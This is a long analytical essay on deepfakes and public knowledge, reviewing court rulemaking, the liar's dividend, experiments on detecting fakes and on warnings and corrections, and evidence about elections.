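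The advisory committee has not approved the draft deepfake rule. UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)* explains that the committee held the draft in reserve in 2025 so that it could act quickly if problems appeared. In its May report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) put off both the deepfake question and a separate draft, Rule 707, for further study. Rule 707 covers openly acknowledged AI evidence, such as a program's judgement that two works of art are similar. In June the committee above the advisory committee sent Rule 707 back for study alongside the deepfake question, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* reports that the advisory committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether either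 rule is needed.

The committee has some reason to wait. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* reports that in a survey the committee commissioned from the Federal Judicial Center, only 15 of the responding judges had encountered deepfake issues, although a majority favoured a rule. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* concludes from the same survey that most federal judges would reject an objection that merely calls the evidence a deepfake. The few cases that Diamantis and colleagues discuss are consistent with this. In 2020, for example, an Illinois appeals court refused to treat all recordings as suspect merely because they are now easy to manipulate.

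Critics think courts are wrong to wait before adopting a rule on deepfakes. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist, says that AI-generated images and sound can strongly affect what jurors perceive and remember. She wants judges to be able to keep a recording from the jury when there is credible evidence that it is fake. The law professor Rebecca Delfino would go further and have judges, not juries, decide whether recordings are authentic. Diamantis and colleagues object to a version in which the judge would also tell jurors not to question the recording, since that instruction wouldn't remove any good reason jurors have to doubt recordings in general.

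The draft rule also seems to work best against imperfect fakes. If a man's confession is perfectly faked, neither he nor an expert can find a flaw in it. He may be able to show that he was somewhere else at the time. If he can't, his only evidence may be his own denial, and it isn't clear whether that would be enough.

### What viewers can borrow from courts

Diamantis and colleagues expect ordinary people to adapt as jurors have. They compare video with online text, which people learned to treat with caution once they realised how many strangers were lying to provoke them. They expect viewers to learn to ask where a video comes from, whether other sources confirm it, and whether it is meant to get them to do something. In time, they say, deepfakes could even make people better at forming beliefs.

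Some viewers will probably improve, but jurors have help that viewers don't. Two opposing parties look for evidence for them, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and a judge makes the jurors hear both sides before they decide. A trial can last for weeks. A viewer who sees 200 short clips in a day would need nearly seven hours to spend two minutes checking each one. She will check a few at most, and has to decide what to do about the rest without the evidence a court would have.

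## The objection that people will disbelieve genuine recordings

Even if viewers became so careful that no deepfake ever fooled anyone again, pessimists could still object that fakes give people a reason, or at least an excuse, to reject genuine recordings.

### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron's "liar's dividend" is the advantage a guilty person gains when people doubt genuine recordings. As the Brennan Center explains their theory, false claims that real content is AI-generated become more persuasive as people learn how realistic deepfakes are. The dividend could therefore grow even if hardly anyone made a deceptive fake.

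In 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed a leaked recording as an AI fake made by his opponents. In it, he and other political figures expressed embarrassing views about the country's 2018 revolution and some of its leading politicians. Ardol posted a statement pointing out that samples of the men's voices were publicly available and that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, even a dead person's. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, investigations showed that the recording was authentic. Ardol's general claims about voice cloning were roughly true, which makes such a lie hard to answer.

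Deepfakes can help guilty people whether or not viewers reason well. If fakes are common, a reasonable viewer gives less weight to a genuine video of a mayor taking a bribe, which helps the mayor even before she denies anything. If fakes are rare but viewers think they are common, she still benefits, but the viewers underestimate how good their evidence is.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, a paper about international criminal trials, says that a false claim that a recording is fake can have procedural value even if it doesn't persuade the judges. This is presumably because the other side has to spend time and money answering it.

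Genuine recordings can also lose credibility without anyone lying. In March 2026 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, released a video to prove that he was alive, and some viewers suspected that AI had made it. Remo's *Liar's Dividend*, a post on a shop's blog, says that Netanyahu then posted a video from a café in which he held up his hands to show that he had five fingers, since AI pictures of people often have six. Software can also cast doubt on genuine images. Hyska's *Deepfakes, Public Announcements, and Political Mobilization* mentions that in 2023, AI-image detectors wrongly flagged pictures of alleged atrocities in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

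Vague accusations of fakery cast doubt on many recordings at once. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest. Popular AI (2026), in *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, points out that he didn't say which images. He may have been referring to actual fakes, but nobody can check a claim that doesn't identify the images, and viewers may apply it to genuine footage too.

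### Politicians who claim that a scandal is fake

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such claims work. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four was still in office. Most participants read about the scandal, but in two of the experiments some watched a video instead.

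The researchers then attributed an invented response to the politician. In one version, the politician called the story fake and said it has become hard to know what is true. In another, the politician called it fake and blamed political opponents. Four of the experiments included a comparison group that saw no response.

Both versions of the claim worked against written reports. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a claim of misinformation. Even members of the other party became more favourable towards the politician.

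The claims mostly failed against video, with no clear gain in support in three of the researchers' four comparisons. In the fourth, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support for politicians caught on video by 0.14 standard deviations, about two thirds of the gain from the same claim against a written report. (Researchers in this field usually call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.) By then the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%, which might explain the change. But the midterm elections had also just taken place and may have made people more loyal to their parties.

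It is unclear how much the claims worked by changing what people believed. In the last experiment, 44% of the comparison group believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with about 35% of those who had read a claim of misinformation. Earlier experiments, which asked a vaguer question, found no clear effect on belief. The claims had no measurable effect on trust in the media compared with silence, although at most a third of the comparison groups trusted the media to begin with.

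An experiment from October 2021 bears directly on whether AI is to blame. Its 2,996 participants read an apology, a plain denial or a claim of misinformation. The claim of misinformation earned more support than the apology, but only 0.06 standard deviations more than the plain denial, a difference that could easily be chance. Schiff and colleagues say this may mean that liars gain no more today than they did in the past, or that plain denials have also become more effective. In a further experiment, they found that fact-checking can eliminate the gains.

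When these experiments took place, nobody could make a convincing video of a politician by typing a sentence, so participants had good reason to think that video was hard to fake. If that is why the claims failed against video, they should work better today.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel ran a later test in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). Participants watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, and imagined finding it on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. People who read the deepfake claim rated the politicians' leadership ability at about 4.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with about 3.0 for those who read the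 apology.

A false claim of fakery did much better than an apology, even against video. But the study had no group that saw no response, so part of the gap may reflect the harm done by apologising, which confirms the accusation. The researchers' analysis suggests that only about a sixth of the gap came from people thinking the video was manipulated. Much of the rest may be because people think better of a politician who hasn't admitted to being drunk at work.

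Another of their figures is more worrying. Participants also rated how likely the video was to have been technically manipulated, with 1 meaning that it wasn't and 4 meaning that they were undecided. People who had just read an apology from the Texas Republican Dade Phelan rated his video 4.09 on average, so they were undecided about a genuine recording that, as far as they knew, Phelan himself had accepted. Slurred speech may be a special case, because slowing down a clip produces a similar effect. Still, the figure suggests that many participants doubted the video without anyone falsely telling them it was fake.

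### Distrust in Ukraine and Sudan

Survey participants have little at stake, so it helps to look at how people react to recordings during a war. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, collected 4,869 tweets from the first seven months of 2022 that mentioned deepfakes together with Zelensky, Putin or Ukraine. They removed spam, bare links to news stories and tweets in languages other than English, German and French, then sorted the remaining 1,231 into themes. One researcher did most of the sorting.

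In 85 of the tweets, fear of deepfakes had undermined the writer's trust in footage from the war. Sixty called real media fake, while only 11 correctly exposed a deepfake. Many of the false accusations were about a genuine video in which a glitch made Putin's hand seem to pass through a microphone. The researchers also counted 155 references to conspiracy theories about deepfaked world leaders, although some of the writers were probably joking, and 21 tweets that called the whole war a deepfake.

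These numbers show that such distrust existed, but not how common it was. The search found only people who used the word "deepfake", so it missed anyone who believed a fake and anyone who accepted genuine footage without comment. People who think a war is a hoax may already have distrusted the news for years. Twomey and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't take earlier conspiracy beliefs into account, and that some accounts may have been spreading doubt deliberately.

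The Sudanese study looked at the most-liked comments under posts on X about two recordings. Of 105 comments on Ardol's lie, 91.4% expressed distrust of it and 1.9% accepted it. The other recording was a voice clone in which the head of the army, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. An Israeli news presenter had shared it as real. Of 106 comments on his post, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% accepted it.

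Most commenters were therefore right to distrust both posts, but their distrust rarely came from examining the recordings. For the voice clone, only about a tenth of the reasons they gave mentioned AI, while more than a third concerned the presenter or his motives. Some people accepted the recording as genuine and defended the order.

About a third of the reasons commenters gave in response to Ardol's statement were that AI couldn't have made the recording. One person pointed out that three men were talking, sometimes over each other, with a satnav in the background. This was a sensible argument in 2023, but it is much weaker now that a generator can produce speech and background noise from a text prompt. A politician who told the same lie today might convince more people.

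Distrust did more damage in the case of Hemedti, the leader of the paramilitary force fighting the army. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that he was dead and that evidence to the contrary was AI-generated. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, surveyed people about the rumour. Of 378 respondents who had later seen a video of him, 47.4% distrusted it or weren't sure about it. The study attributes this mainly to motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what one wants to be true, since many Sudanese had reason to want Hemedti dead. Deepfakes were still rare in Sudan, so people had little reason to suspect one, but they had heard enough about AI to use it as an excuse for dismissing the video.

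### Knowing what other people believe

Hyska argues that deepfakes could do harm even if everyone kept believing genuine videos. Her argument depends on the distinction between mutual knowledge and common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone in the group knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows *that*, and so on.

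She illustrates the difference with a small town called Corruptionville. One night the mayor steals public money from the town square. All the residents see it from their windows, but each thinks that nobody else did. They trust the mayor and distrust each other, and everyone knows this. A resident called Betty has filmed the theft, and she plays the video at a town meeting. The residents already knew that the mayor was a thief, but now they learn that their neighbours know too, because everyone accepts that video shows what happened, whoever is playing it.

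Hyska then supposes that the mayor has been secretly sending the residents deepfakes. The residents have learned to be wary of video, and know that their neighbours are too. When Betty plays her video, each resident can tell that it is genuine because they saw the theft. But each expects the neighbours to take the mayor's side against Betty's recording. So they all believe the video without knowing that the others do.

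This matters because many people will act only if they expect others to join them. One of Hyska's imagined residents wants to hold the mayor to account. Acting is worth 1 to her if the others know about the theft, because they will then act too, and −1 if they don't. Staying at home is worth 0. If she thinks the probability that the others know is *p*, the expected value of acting is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so she should act only if *p* is more than one half. Suppose Betty's video makes her 90% sure that the others know when nobody has heard of deepfakes, but only 30% sure when everyone is wary of them. The expected value of acting falls from 0.8 to −0.4, although she is equally certain in both cases that the mayor is guilty.

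Another resident is the mayor's friend and would prefer to do nothing. He will act only if the others know that he knows, because staying at home would then make him look like a crony. Deepfakes help him too, because he can say he thought the video was fake.

Hyska thinks videos of police violence work partly by creating common knowledge. Many Black Americans knew about this violence from experience long before Darnella Frazier filmed the killing of George Floyd, so the video can't have mobilised them just by revealing that such violence happens. The video also let them know that millions of other people had seen the same thing. By one estimate, between 15 and 26 million Americans joined the protests that followed.

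Harris and Habgood-Coote can reply that people will still believe videos from sources they trust. Hyska answers that this isn't enough to create common knowledge. Even if you and I trust the same broadcaster, neither of us can count on the other to have believed its report without knowing that the other trusts it. Strangers in a divided country often don't know this about each other. She expects video to continue to create common knowledge, but mostly within groups whose members already know they trust the same sources.

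This reply seems right, but events can make a video's authenticity common knowledge in other ways. When the police chief fired the officers in Frazier's video, everyone learned it was genuine, including people who would never have taken her word for it. Admissions, court rulings and matching reports from rival outlets can do the same. But these often come only because somebody first took the video seriously, so they can't completely replace that initial trust.

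People can also organise without video. Hyska points out that the #MeToo movement relied mostly on women's testimony, although a recording of Harvey Weinstein played an important part. In Corruptionville, the residents could speak up one after another, each making it safer for the next. Several people would then have to take a risk, rather than only Betty. So Hyska's argument gives good reason to expect deepfakes to make collective action slower and more dangerous, but not to prevent it.

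### Whether this distrust is a loss

Optimists can say that much of this disbelief is reasonable. If a clip with no known source is weak evidence, viewers are right to give it little weight. Many participants in the experiments may have been doing this, since Schiff and colleagues cropped the news banners out of their videos, and Grohmann and colleagues asked people to imagine finding theirs on social media. Someone who sees only an unsourced clip and a politician's denial has reason to hesitate.

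This defends the viewers' reasoning, but it doesn't show that they have lost nothing. Someone who doubts a genuine video of a mayor taking a bribe may have reasoned perfectly, but before deepfakes the same reasoning would have left her more confident, and so closer to the truth. Because video is now weaker evidence, she is worse informed and the guilty mayor benefits.

People's distrust also extends beyond unsourced clips. Thirty of the tweets about Ukraine expressed distrust of journalists and news media, the sources on which Harris's argument relies. A viewer who doubts a careful broadcaster's footage as much as an anonymous account's has made a mistake, even if she was right to doubt the anonymous account.

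### Whether alarm causes the distrust

Harris warns that alarm about deepfakes may produce the distrust it predicts. The Ukrainian study by Twomey and colleagues gives this some support. Their search found 441 tweets from 2 February 2022, three weeks before the invasion, largely because of spam and news coverage of American and Ukrainian warnings about Russian deepfakes. The deepfake of Zelenskyy surrendering didn't appear until mid-March. The researchers also removed 1,984 tweets that only passed on news stories, more than the 1,231 they analysed. They suggest that the coverage may be out of proportion to the threat and may itself be adding to the distrust.

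Showing people what the technology can do may also backfire. The Ukrainian government released a computer-generated video of Paris under bombardment to make other Europeans imagine being attacked. Some Twitter users concluded that a government that could make this might have faked its other evidence. Twomey and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training people to spot deepfakes reduced their ability to recognise genuine media by 9%.

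But the warnings probably did some good too. In 36 tweets, people reacted to the Zelenskyy deepfake as something they had been expecting. The video was clumsy and might have failed anyway, but viewers are harder to fool when they already know that an enemy plans to fake a surrender.

Even if alarm about deepfakes does cause distrust, the pessimists could still be right about the damage. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can make its customers withdraw their money until it does fail, and they are harmed even though the rumour was false at first. If Hyska is right, the problem is worse, because a warning on the evening news is public. Each viewer becomes warier of video and also learns that everyone else has heard the same warning.

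Harris's point is most useful as advice about how to warn people. In 2022, one could reasonably say that the warnings overstated what the technology could do. That is much harder to say now, and keeping quiet about convincing fakes would leave people easier to fool. Telling people which kinds of clip to doubt, and how to check them, should do less harm than telling them they can no longer believe what they see.

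### What would show that deepfakes are to blame

People denied genuine evidence before they could blame AI. Schiff and colleagues give several examples from 2017, when few people had heard of deepfakes. Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, suggested that photographs of police violence in Catalonia were fake. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, said that tapes of him insulting women and Black people were "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had authenticated them. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, dismissed a report by Amnesty International, saying that anyone can forge anything these days.

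These examples show that liars can deny things without deepfakes, but they don't show how many people believed the denials. In the American experiments, claims of misinformation worked much better against written reports than against video. If deepfakes make such claims work as well against video as against text, liars will benefit considerably, even though the tactic is old.

Researchers could test this by showing people the same genuine video and varying only the politician's response, which could be silence, a plain denial, a claim that opponents had edited the footage or a claim that it was a deepfake. If the deepfake claim worked best, AI would be giving liars a more effective excuse than they had before. Schiff and colleagues compared a plain denial with a claim of misinformation only for written reports, while Grohmann and colleagues used video but compared the deepfake claim only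 with an apology.

Repeating such an experiment every year would also help show whether deepfakes cause the disbelief. If they do, denials of video should gradually become as effective as denials of text. If people are becoming more distrustful in general, both should become more effective together. The evidence from 2021 and 2022 is mixed. The gain from blaming opponents rose for video, from no clear gain to 0.14 standard deviations, but it also rose for text, from 0.15 to 0.21.

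Old recordings would make another good test. Nobody can have used deep learning to fake a video that a library has held since 1995. If people who know this doubt such a video as readily as a clip from last week, something other than deepfakes must explain their distrust. If they doubt only the recent clip, deepfakes are a much more likely explanation.

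## Whether viewers can detect fakes and disregard them after a warning

Distrust of recordings would do little harm if viewers distrusted only the fakes. To do that, they would need to recognise fakes and ignore a clip once they know it is fake. Recent experiments suggest that people are poor at recognising fakes and only partly succeed at ignoring clips they know are fake.

### Telling fakes from genuine recordings

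In a typical detection experiment, people look at genuine and AI-generated material and say which is which. If half of it is fake, guessing gives a score of about 50%. The overall score can hide a bias toward one answer, because someone who calls everything fake will also score 50%, catching every fake but rejecting every genuine clip.

In 2021 Köbis and colleagues found that people couldn't tell deepfake videos from genuine ones better than chance and overestimated their ability to do so, according to *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*. Later studies have not changed this finding much. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* combines 56 papers with 86,155 participants, who on the whole did not detect fakes significantly better than chance. For audio, a preliminary version of the same analysis, *As good as chance*, gives an average accuracy of 62%, but the results varied so much that the true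 figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 83%. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combines 36 studies of still pictures of faces. Its 13,197 participants were right 56.1% of the time, slightly better than chance, and did better on real faces than on fake ones.

These averages mix clumsy fakes with excellent ones, so experiments with recent generators are helpful. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, asked 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists to label 22 video clips, of which 12 were AI-generated or AI-edited and 10 were genuine. The researchers compressed the clips repeatedly, as social media platforms do when people repost a video. They also cropped some clips and changed the speed of others to remove clues that might give the fakes away. The participants caught 44.5% of the fakes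 and wrongly flagged about a third of the genuine clips. Overall, they labelled 54.7% of the clips correctly, about what they would have scored by calling every clip fake. The specialists did no better than the students. None of the 18 software detectors the researchers tested could catch more than 15% of the fakes without wrongly flagging more than 1% of genuine videos.

By these figures, viewers learn little from how a clip looks. Participants accepted 67% of the genuine clips and 55% of the fakes, so a genuine clip is only about 1.2 times as likely as a fake to look real to a viewer. In the bribery example, deepfakes left the viewer about 9% confident that the mayor took the bribe. If she studies the video and decides that it looks real, her confidence should rise to about 11%.

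Other experiments with video have given somewhat better results. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips, half of them AI-generated, to 87 people with no relevant expertise, who could replay each clip as often as they liked. The participants were right 60% of the time. They recognised 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had generated from text. They mistook genuine footage of natural scenery for AI-generated video slightly more than half of the time.

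In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers judged each of 16,038 generated and 1,812 genuine videos, and could say they were uncertain. They correctly identified 60.3% of the generated videos and 71.9% of the genuine ones, though some generators fooled them much more often than others.

Fake voices may be harder to detect than fake faces. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on both. Participants classified 65.5% of the faces correctly but only 54% of the voices. Half the voices were clones of real speakers, and participants took 49% of the clones for human and 44% of the human voices for AI. Their confidence was somewhat related to their accuracy on faces, but not on voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet)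 hyperrealistic* reports that listeners do better with AI voices that don't copy a particular person. But a fraudster who wants to pass for a company director needs a clone.

Results for still pictures vary even more. The best come from a study of 50,444 people, summarised in *What you see is not what you get anymore*. Participants correctly identified 76% of AI-generated photographs and 74% of genuine ones, and the pictures included group scenes and full-figure shots as well as portraits. But in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants identified only 20% of the faces generated by ChatGPT as fake and 62% of the real photographs as real, so they accepted fake faces as real more often than real ones.

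People can detect some fakes, and an optimist might hope that they will improve with practice. But the tools for making fakes are improving too, so people's scores on last year's generators may overstate how well they do with this year's. A forger can also generate several versions and post only the most convincing.

### Clips in a feed

People usually see clips with a caption, an account name and comments, but the participants in these experiments had none of these. Someone who sees a grainy video of an explosion might learn from the first comment that it comes from a video game. In this respect the experiments understate people's ability to avoid deception.

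In other respects these experiments probably make people look better at spotting fakes than they are. Participants know that some of the clips are fake and have nothing to do except look for signs of it. Ivory and colleagues found that people still leaned towards answering "real", and expect this tendency to be stronger in everyday life, where nothing has made people suspicious. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which people who saw only genuine videos were almost as likely to report something unusual as people who saw a deepfake among them. When the researchers asked participants to pick out the one deepfake from five videos, 21.6% succeeded, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

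Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, asked 601 people to write down their thoughts about a video they had just watched, so as not to prompt suspicion. Some saw a plausible deepfake of the American politician Nancy Pelosi calling for the parties to come together, which was close to things she had really said. Others saw implausible deepfakes of her attacking her own party or praising her opponents, which made some viewers doubt the footage. Those who distrusted the plausible video mostly said that Pelosi was insincere, so they apparently still believed that she had said the words in the fake video.

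This fits the experience of Mark Satta, who fell for the fake pictures of Trump and Vance within a week. In Justice Everywhere, he says he had always expected to be fooled first by something important, such as a fake speech by a world leader, not by such banal pictures. He thinks he has probably fallen for other fakes without noticing, since he glances at far more than he thinks about.

Viewers who tried to be as suspicious in a feed as they are in a laboratory would reject many genuine clips. Suppose that 10 of the next 1,000 clips a viewer sees are fake, and that she judges them as accurately as the participants in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. She would catch four or five of the fakes and reject about 330 genuine clips.

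### Whether training helps

The philosopher Taylor Matthews worries that deepfakes will make people cynical about everything they see online. He proposes that people train a "digital sensibility", a sensitivity to both the merits and the faults of online content. Sensitivity to merits matters because someone who learns to reject more fakes but also more genuine recordings has become more suspicious, not necessarily more discerning.

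Training seems to improve detection a little. Stockner and colleagues found an average accuracy of 62.2% in experiments that tried to help people detect fake faces, compared with 56.1% across all the experiments. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a study in which people classified 48.2% of faces correctly without training and 59% after seeing examples of flaws in AI-generated faces. But *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, describes the results of such efforts as mixed. Ivory and colleagues point out that some training makes people more sceptical without making them more accurate.

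Training in how to spot flaws also goes out of date quickly. Once forgers can reproduce natural blinking, a viewer who has learned to check for it may be more confident in a fake than she would have been without training. The skill does not transfer easily either. In the experiment by Ivory and colleagues, people who were good at recognising fake faces were hardly any better than others at recognising fake voices. The participants who relied most on skin texture did best with faces, while those who listened for breathing did best with voices.

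If a digital sensibility means a trained ability to spot fakes, the evidence for it is weak. Matthews's idea is more promising if it means knowing which clips to check and where to look, because that skill doesn't become useless when fakes improve. This is close to Harris's advice about sources, but people may find such habits hard to keep up while scrolling.

### Watching a video that you know is fake

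A warning that a video is fake is an undercutting defeater, so a reasonable person who fully accepts it will judge the matter as if she had never seen the video.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people disregard a deepfake after a warning. In their first two experiments, American participants watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seems to admit in a bar that he took a bribe. Some first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group saw a version with slot machine sounds covering the incriminating words. Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 for "impossible to say".

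In the first experiment, which had 175 participants, people who had read the warning gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. This is a large effect, at 0.96 standard deviations. In the second, with 275 participants, the averages were 0.62 and −0.29, a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. People who watched the deepfake without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14, so the warning removed roughly 60% of the video's influence.

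Some of these people may not have believed the warning. But 52 of the 75 people who received it in the first experiment agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. Only 12 of the 100 people in the control group judged him guilty on the basis of their video. A third experiment, with 223 British participants, used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Half of the people who received and believed the warning still concluded from the video that she had eaten meat.

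There are two reasons not to take these figures at face value. One is that people who said the video was a deepfake were not all certain of it, since the scale included "maybe yes". Suppose a viewer would have thought Carter as likely to be guilty as not without the video, and that a genuine confession would prove him guilty. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that the confession is fake, she should be about 65% confident that he is guilty. So a viewer who thinks the video is probably fake may still be right to give it some weight.

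The other is that John Carter is fictional. Participants judging whether he took a bribe may treat his confession as part of the story, much as people call a film character a murderer while knowing that nobody died. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, although they found no sign of it in participants' written explanations.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain, for *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, including a statement by a local politician who complained that the road was dangerous. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness names the politician as the driver. People warned that the video was a deepfake, and so probably false, were less inclined to think him guilty than those who watched it without a warning,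 but more inclined than those who had only read the account. In the second experiment, some people also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. Together, the warning and this information only about halved the video's effect.

Psychologists have found that written misinformation also often continues to influence people after a clear correction. One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in the story. The accident must have had a driver, and the participants had no other suspect. This suggests that a correction should say what really happened, if anyone knows, and not only that the video is fake.

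Warning labels on social media posts seem to have modest effects. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments, and had a smaller effect on people's willingness to share the posts. In *From AI labels to trust*, labels on AI-generated videos made them seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust or on people's intention to share them.

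Vague warnings may be worse than none. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, some people read only a reminder that deepfake videos exist. The reminder made them no more likely to recognise the deepfake, but among people who watched the genuine version, in which an actor played Carter, it lowered his average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49.

### Corrections that work

Some researchers have found that people can recover almost completely from the effects of a deepfake once it is corrected. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 people false material that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal about sex, corruption or prejudice. The fake videos damaged the politician's reputation and made people less willing to vote for the politician, but a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes eliminated it. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and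 a Dream* (2025), deepfakes gave some of the 443 participants false memories of political scandals that never happened, and in some cases reduced their intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%. The researchers then told participants the truth, and a follow-up study with 300 people found no lasting change in their beliefs or memories.

These corrections came after the video, whereas Clark and Lewandowsky gave their warning beforehand, and a fact-check usually contains more information than a warning. But these differences can't be the whole explanation. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. The Americans saw a deepfake in which Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the people who had attacked the Capitol, and the Dutch saw one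 of a moderate politician, Sybrand Buma, attacking immigration. Most viewers found the videos hard to believe, and a point-by-point fact-check made them even less believable. Viewers still thought less of both politicians, and the fact-check did not reverse this. Some participants had read tips beforehand on how to question news sources, but the tips had almost no effect.

The politicians' reputations suffered most among people who had supported them, presumably because their opponents already had little respect for them. Viewers did not change their opinions about the Capitol attack, and most of the damage to the politicians' reputations had faded by the end of the week.

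### Associations without belief

Harris argues in *Video on demand* that deepfakes can create associations in viewers who don't believe them. He thinks this can happen even if a video looks realistic and viewers reject it only because they distrust its source. The people who disbelieved the Pelosi video but thought less of her fit his argument.

Harris suggests that such associations may be what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls "aliefs", although his argument doesn't depend on this. An alief is an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes, as when someone trembles on a glass walkway that she knows will hold her. One of Harris's examples is an obviously edited video of Joe Biden, not a deepfake, that Donald Trump shared before the 2020 election. It could damage Biden's image without deceiving anyone.

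Much of this harm has nothing to do with knowledge. Harris mentions a puzzle from the philosopher Carl Öhman about why it is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of someone for private use if it isn't wrong to fantasise about them. Harris thinks part of the answer may be that video creates stronger associations than fantasy. The maker knows the video is fake, so the victim is the person it shows. Similarly, a viewer who feels colder towards Pelosi but knows she never defended the attackers has no false belief about what she said.

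But associations can affect what people believe later. Suppose a viewer would normally give a rumour about a politician a 10% chance of being true, but a fake she recognised immediately has left her so suspicious of him that she gives it 20%. She then sees a video that is ten times as likely to appear if the rumour is true as if it is false. She will be about 71% confident in the rumour, compared with about 53% without the fake. The fake has distorted her judgement even though she never believed it. If Clark and Lewandowsky's participants meant their answers literally, the damage was more direct, because whether Carter took a bribe is a question of fact. False memories also plainly damage knowledge for as long as they last.

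Harris can still argue that these effects don't change what viewers are entitled to believe. Someone who lets a known fake influence her judgement has made a mistake, and her mistake doesn't make the video better evidence. So his advice to trust the right sources remains sound, but viewers who follow it and reject the fake can still end up with less accurate beliefs about the world.

The evidence doesn't show that deepfakes are special in this respect. In Dan's experiment, cheap fakes did as much damage as deepfakes, though false text alone did no substantial damage. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text. Both results fit Habgood-Coote's view that deepfakes worsen an old problem without creating a new one.

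How much a fake damages a reputation may depend on repetition. In the experiment that Petrova describes, watching the Pelosi video a second time lowered Americans' opinion of her further but did not make the video more believable. Her reputation then had several days to recover. A politician whose opponents posted a new fake every morning, perhaps at a cost of little more than a dollar each, would not get that time.

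## Whether the predicted damage to public knowledge has occurred

Experiments can show how a deepfake affects its viewers, but not how much deepfakes have damaged public knowledge. There should be some evidence about that by now, because some writers were already worried about the 2020 American election, and Rini, who published her argument that year, was looking only five or ten years ahead.

Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, argues that the record counts against the pessimists:

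1. If the pessimists were right, deepfakes would probably have affected elections by now.
2. There is no evidence that they have.
3. So there is reason to think that the pessimists are wrong.

He is arguing against people, including Rini, who expect deepfakes to damage democratic procedures, mainly elections. His argument doesn't affect Fallis's claim about evidence, because the likelihood ratio of videos can fall without changing the result of any election.

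Cavedon-Taylor points out that deepfakes harmed women almost at once. A British woman known as "Jodie" found deepfakes of herself online and learned that a close friend from university had made them, and in 2024 pornographic fakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread from an anonymous forum to the big social networks. Elections suffered no comparable harm. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's campaign shared fake pictures of Donald Trump, his rival for the Republican nomination, hugging Anthony Fauci, a government doctor whom many Republicans disliked. Half a year later DeSantis dropped out and endorsed Trump, who won the presidency. Politicians themselves made the most damaging false claim after the 2020 election, that the vote was rigged.

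### Whether to wait for better fakes

A pessimist can answer that it is too early to judge. A pornographic deepfake can do harm even if nobody thinks it is real, but a fake meant to mislead voters has to convince them. The damage to elections may therefore come only when fakes are impossible to tell from real recordings.

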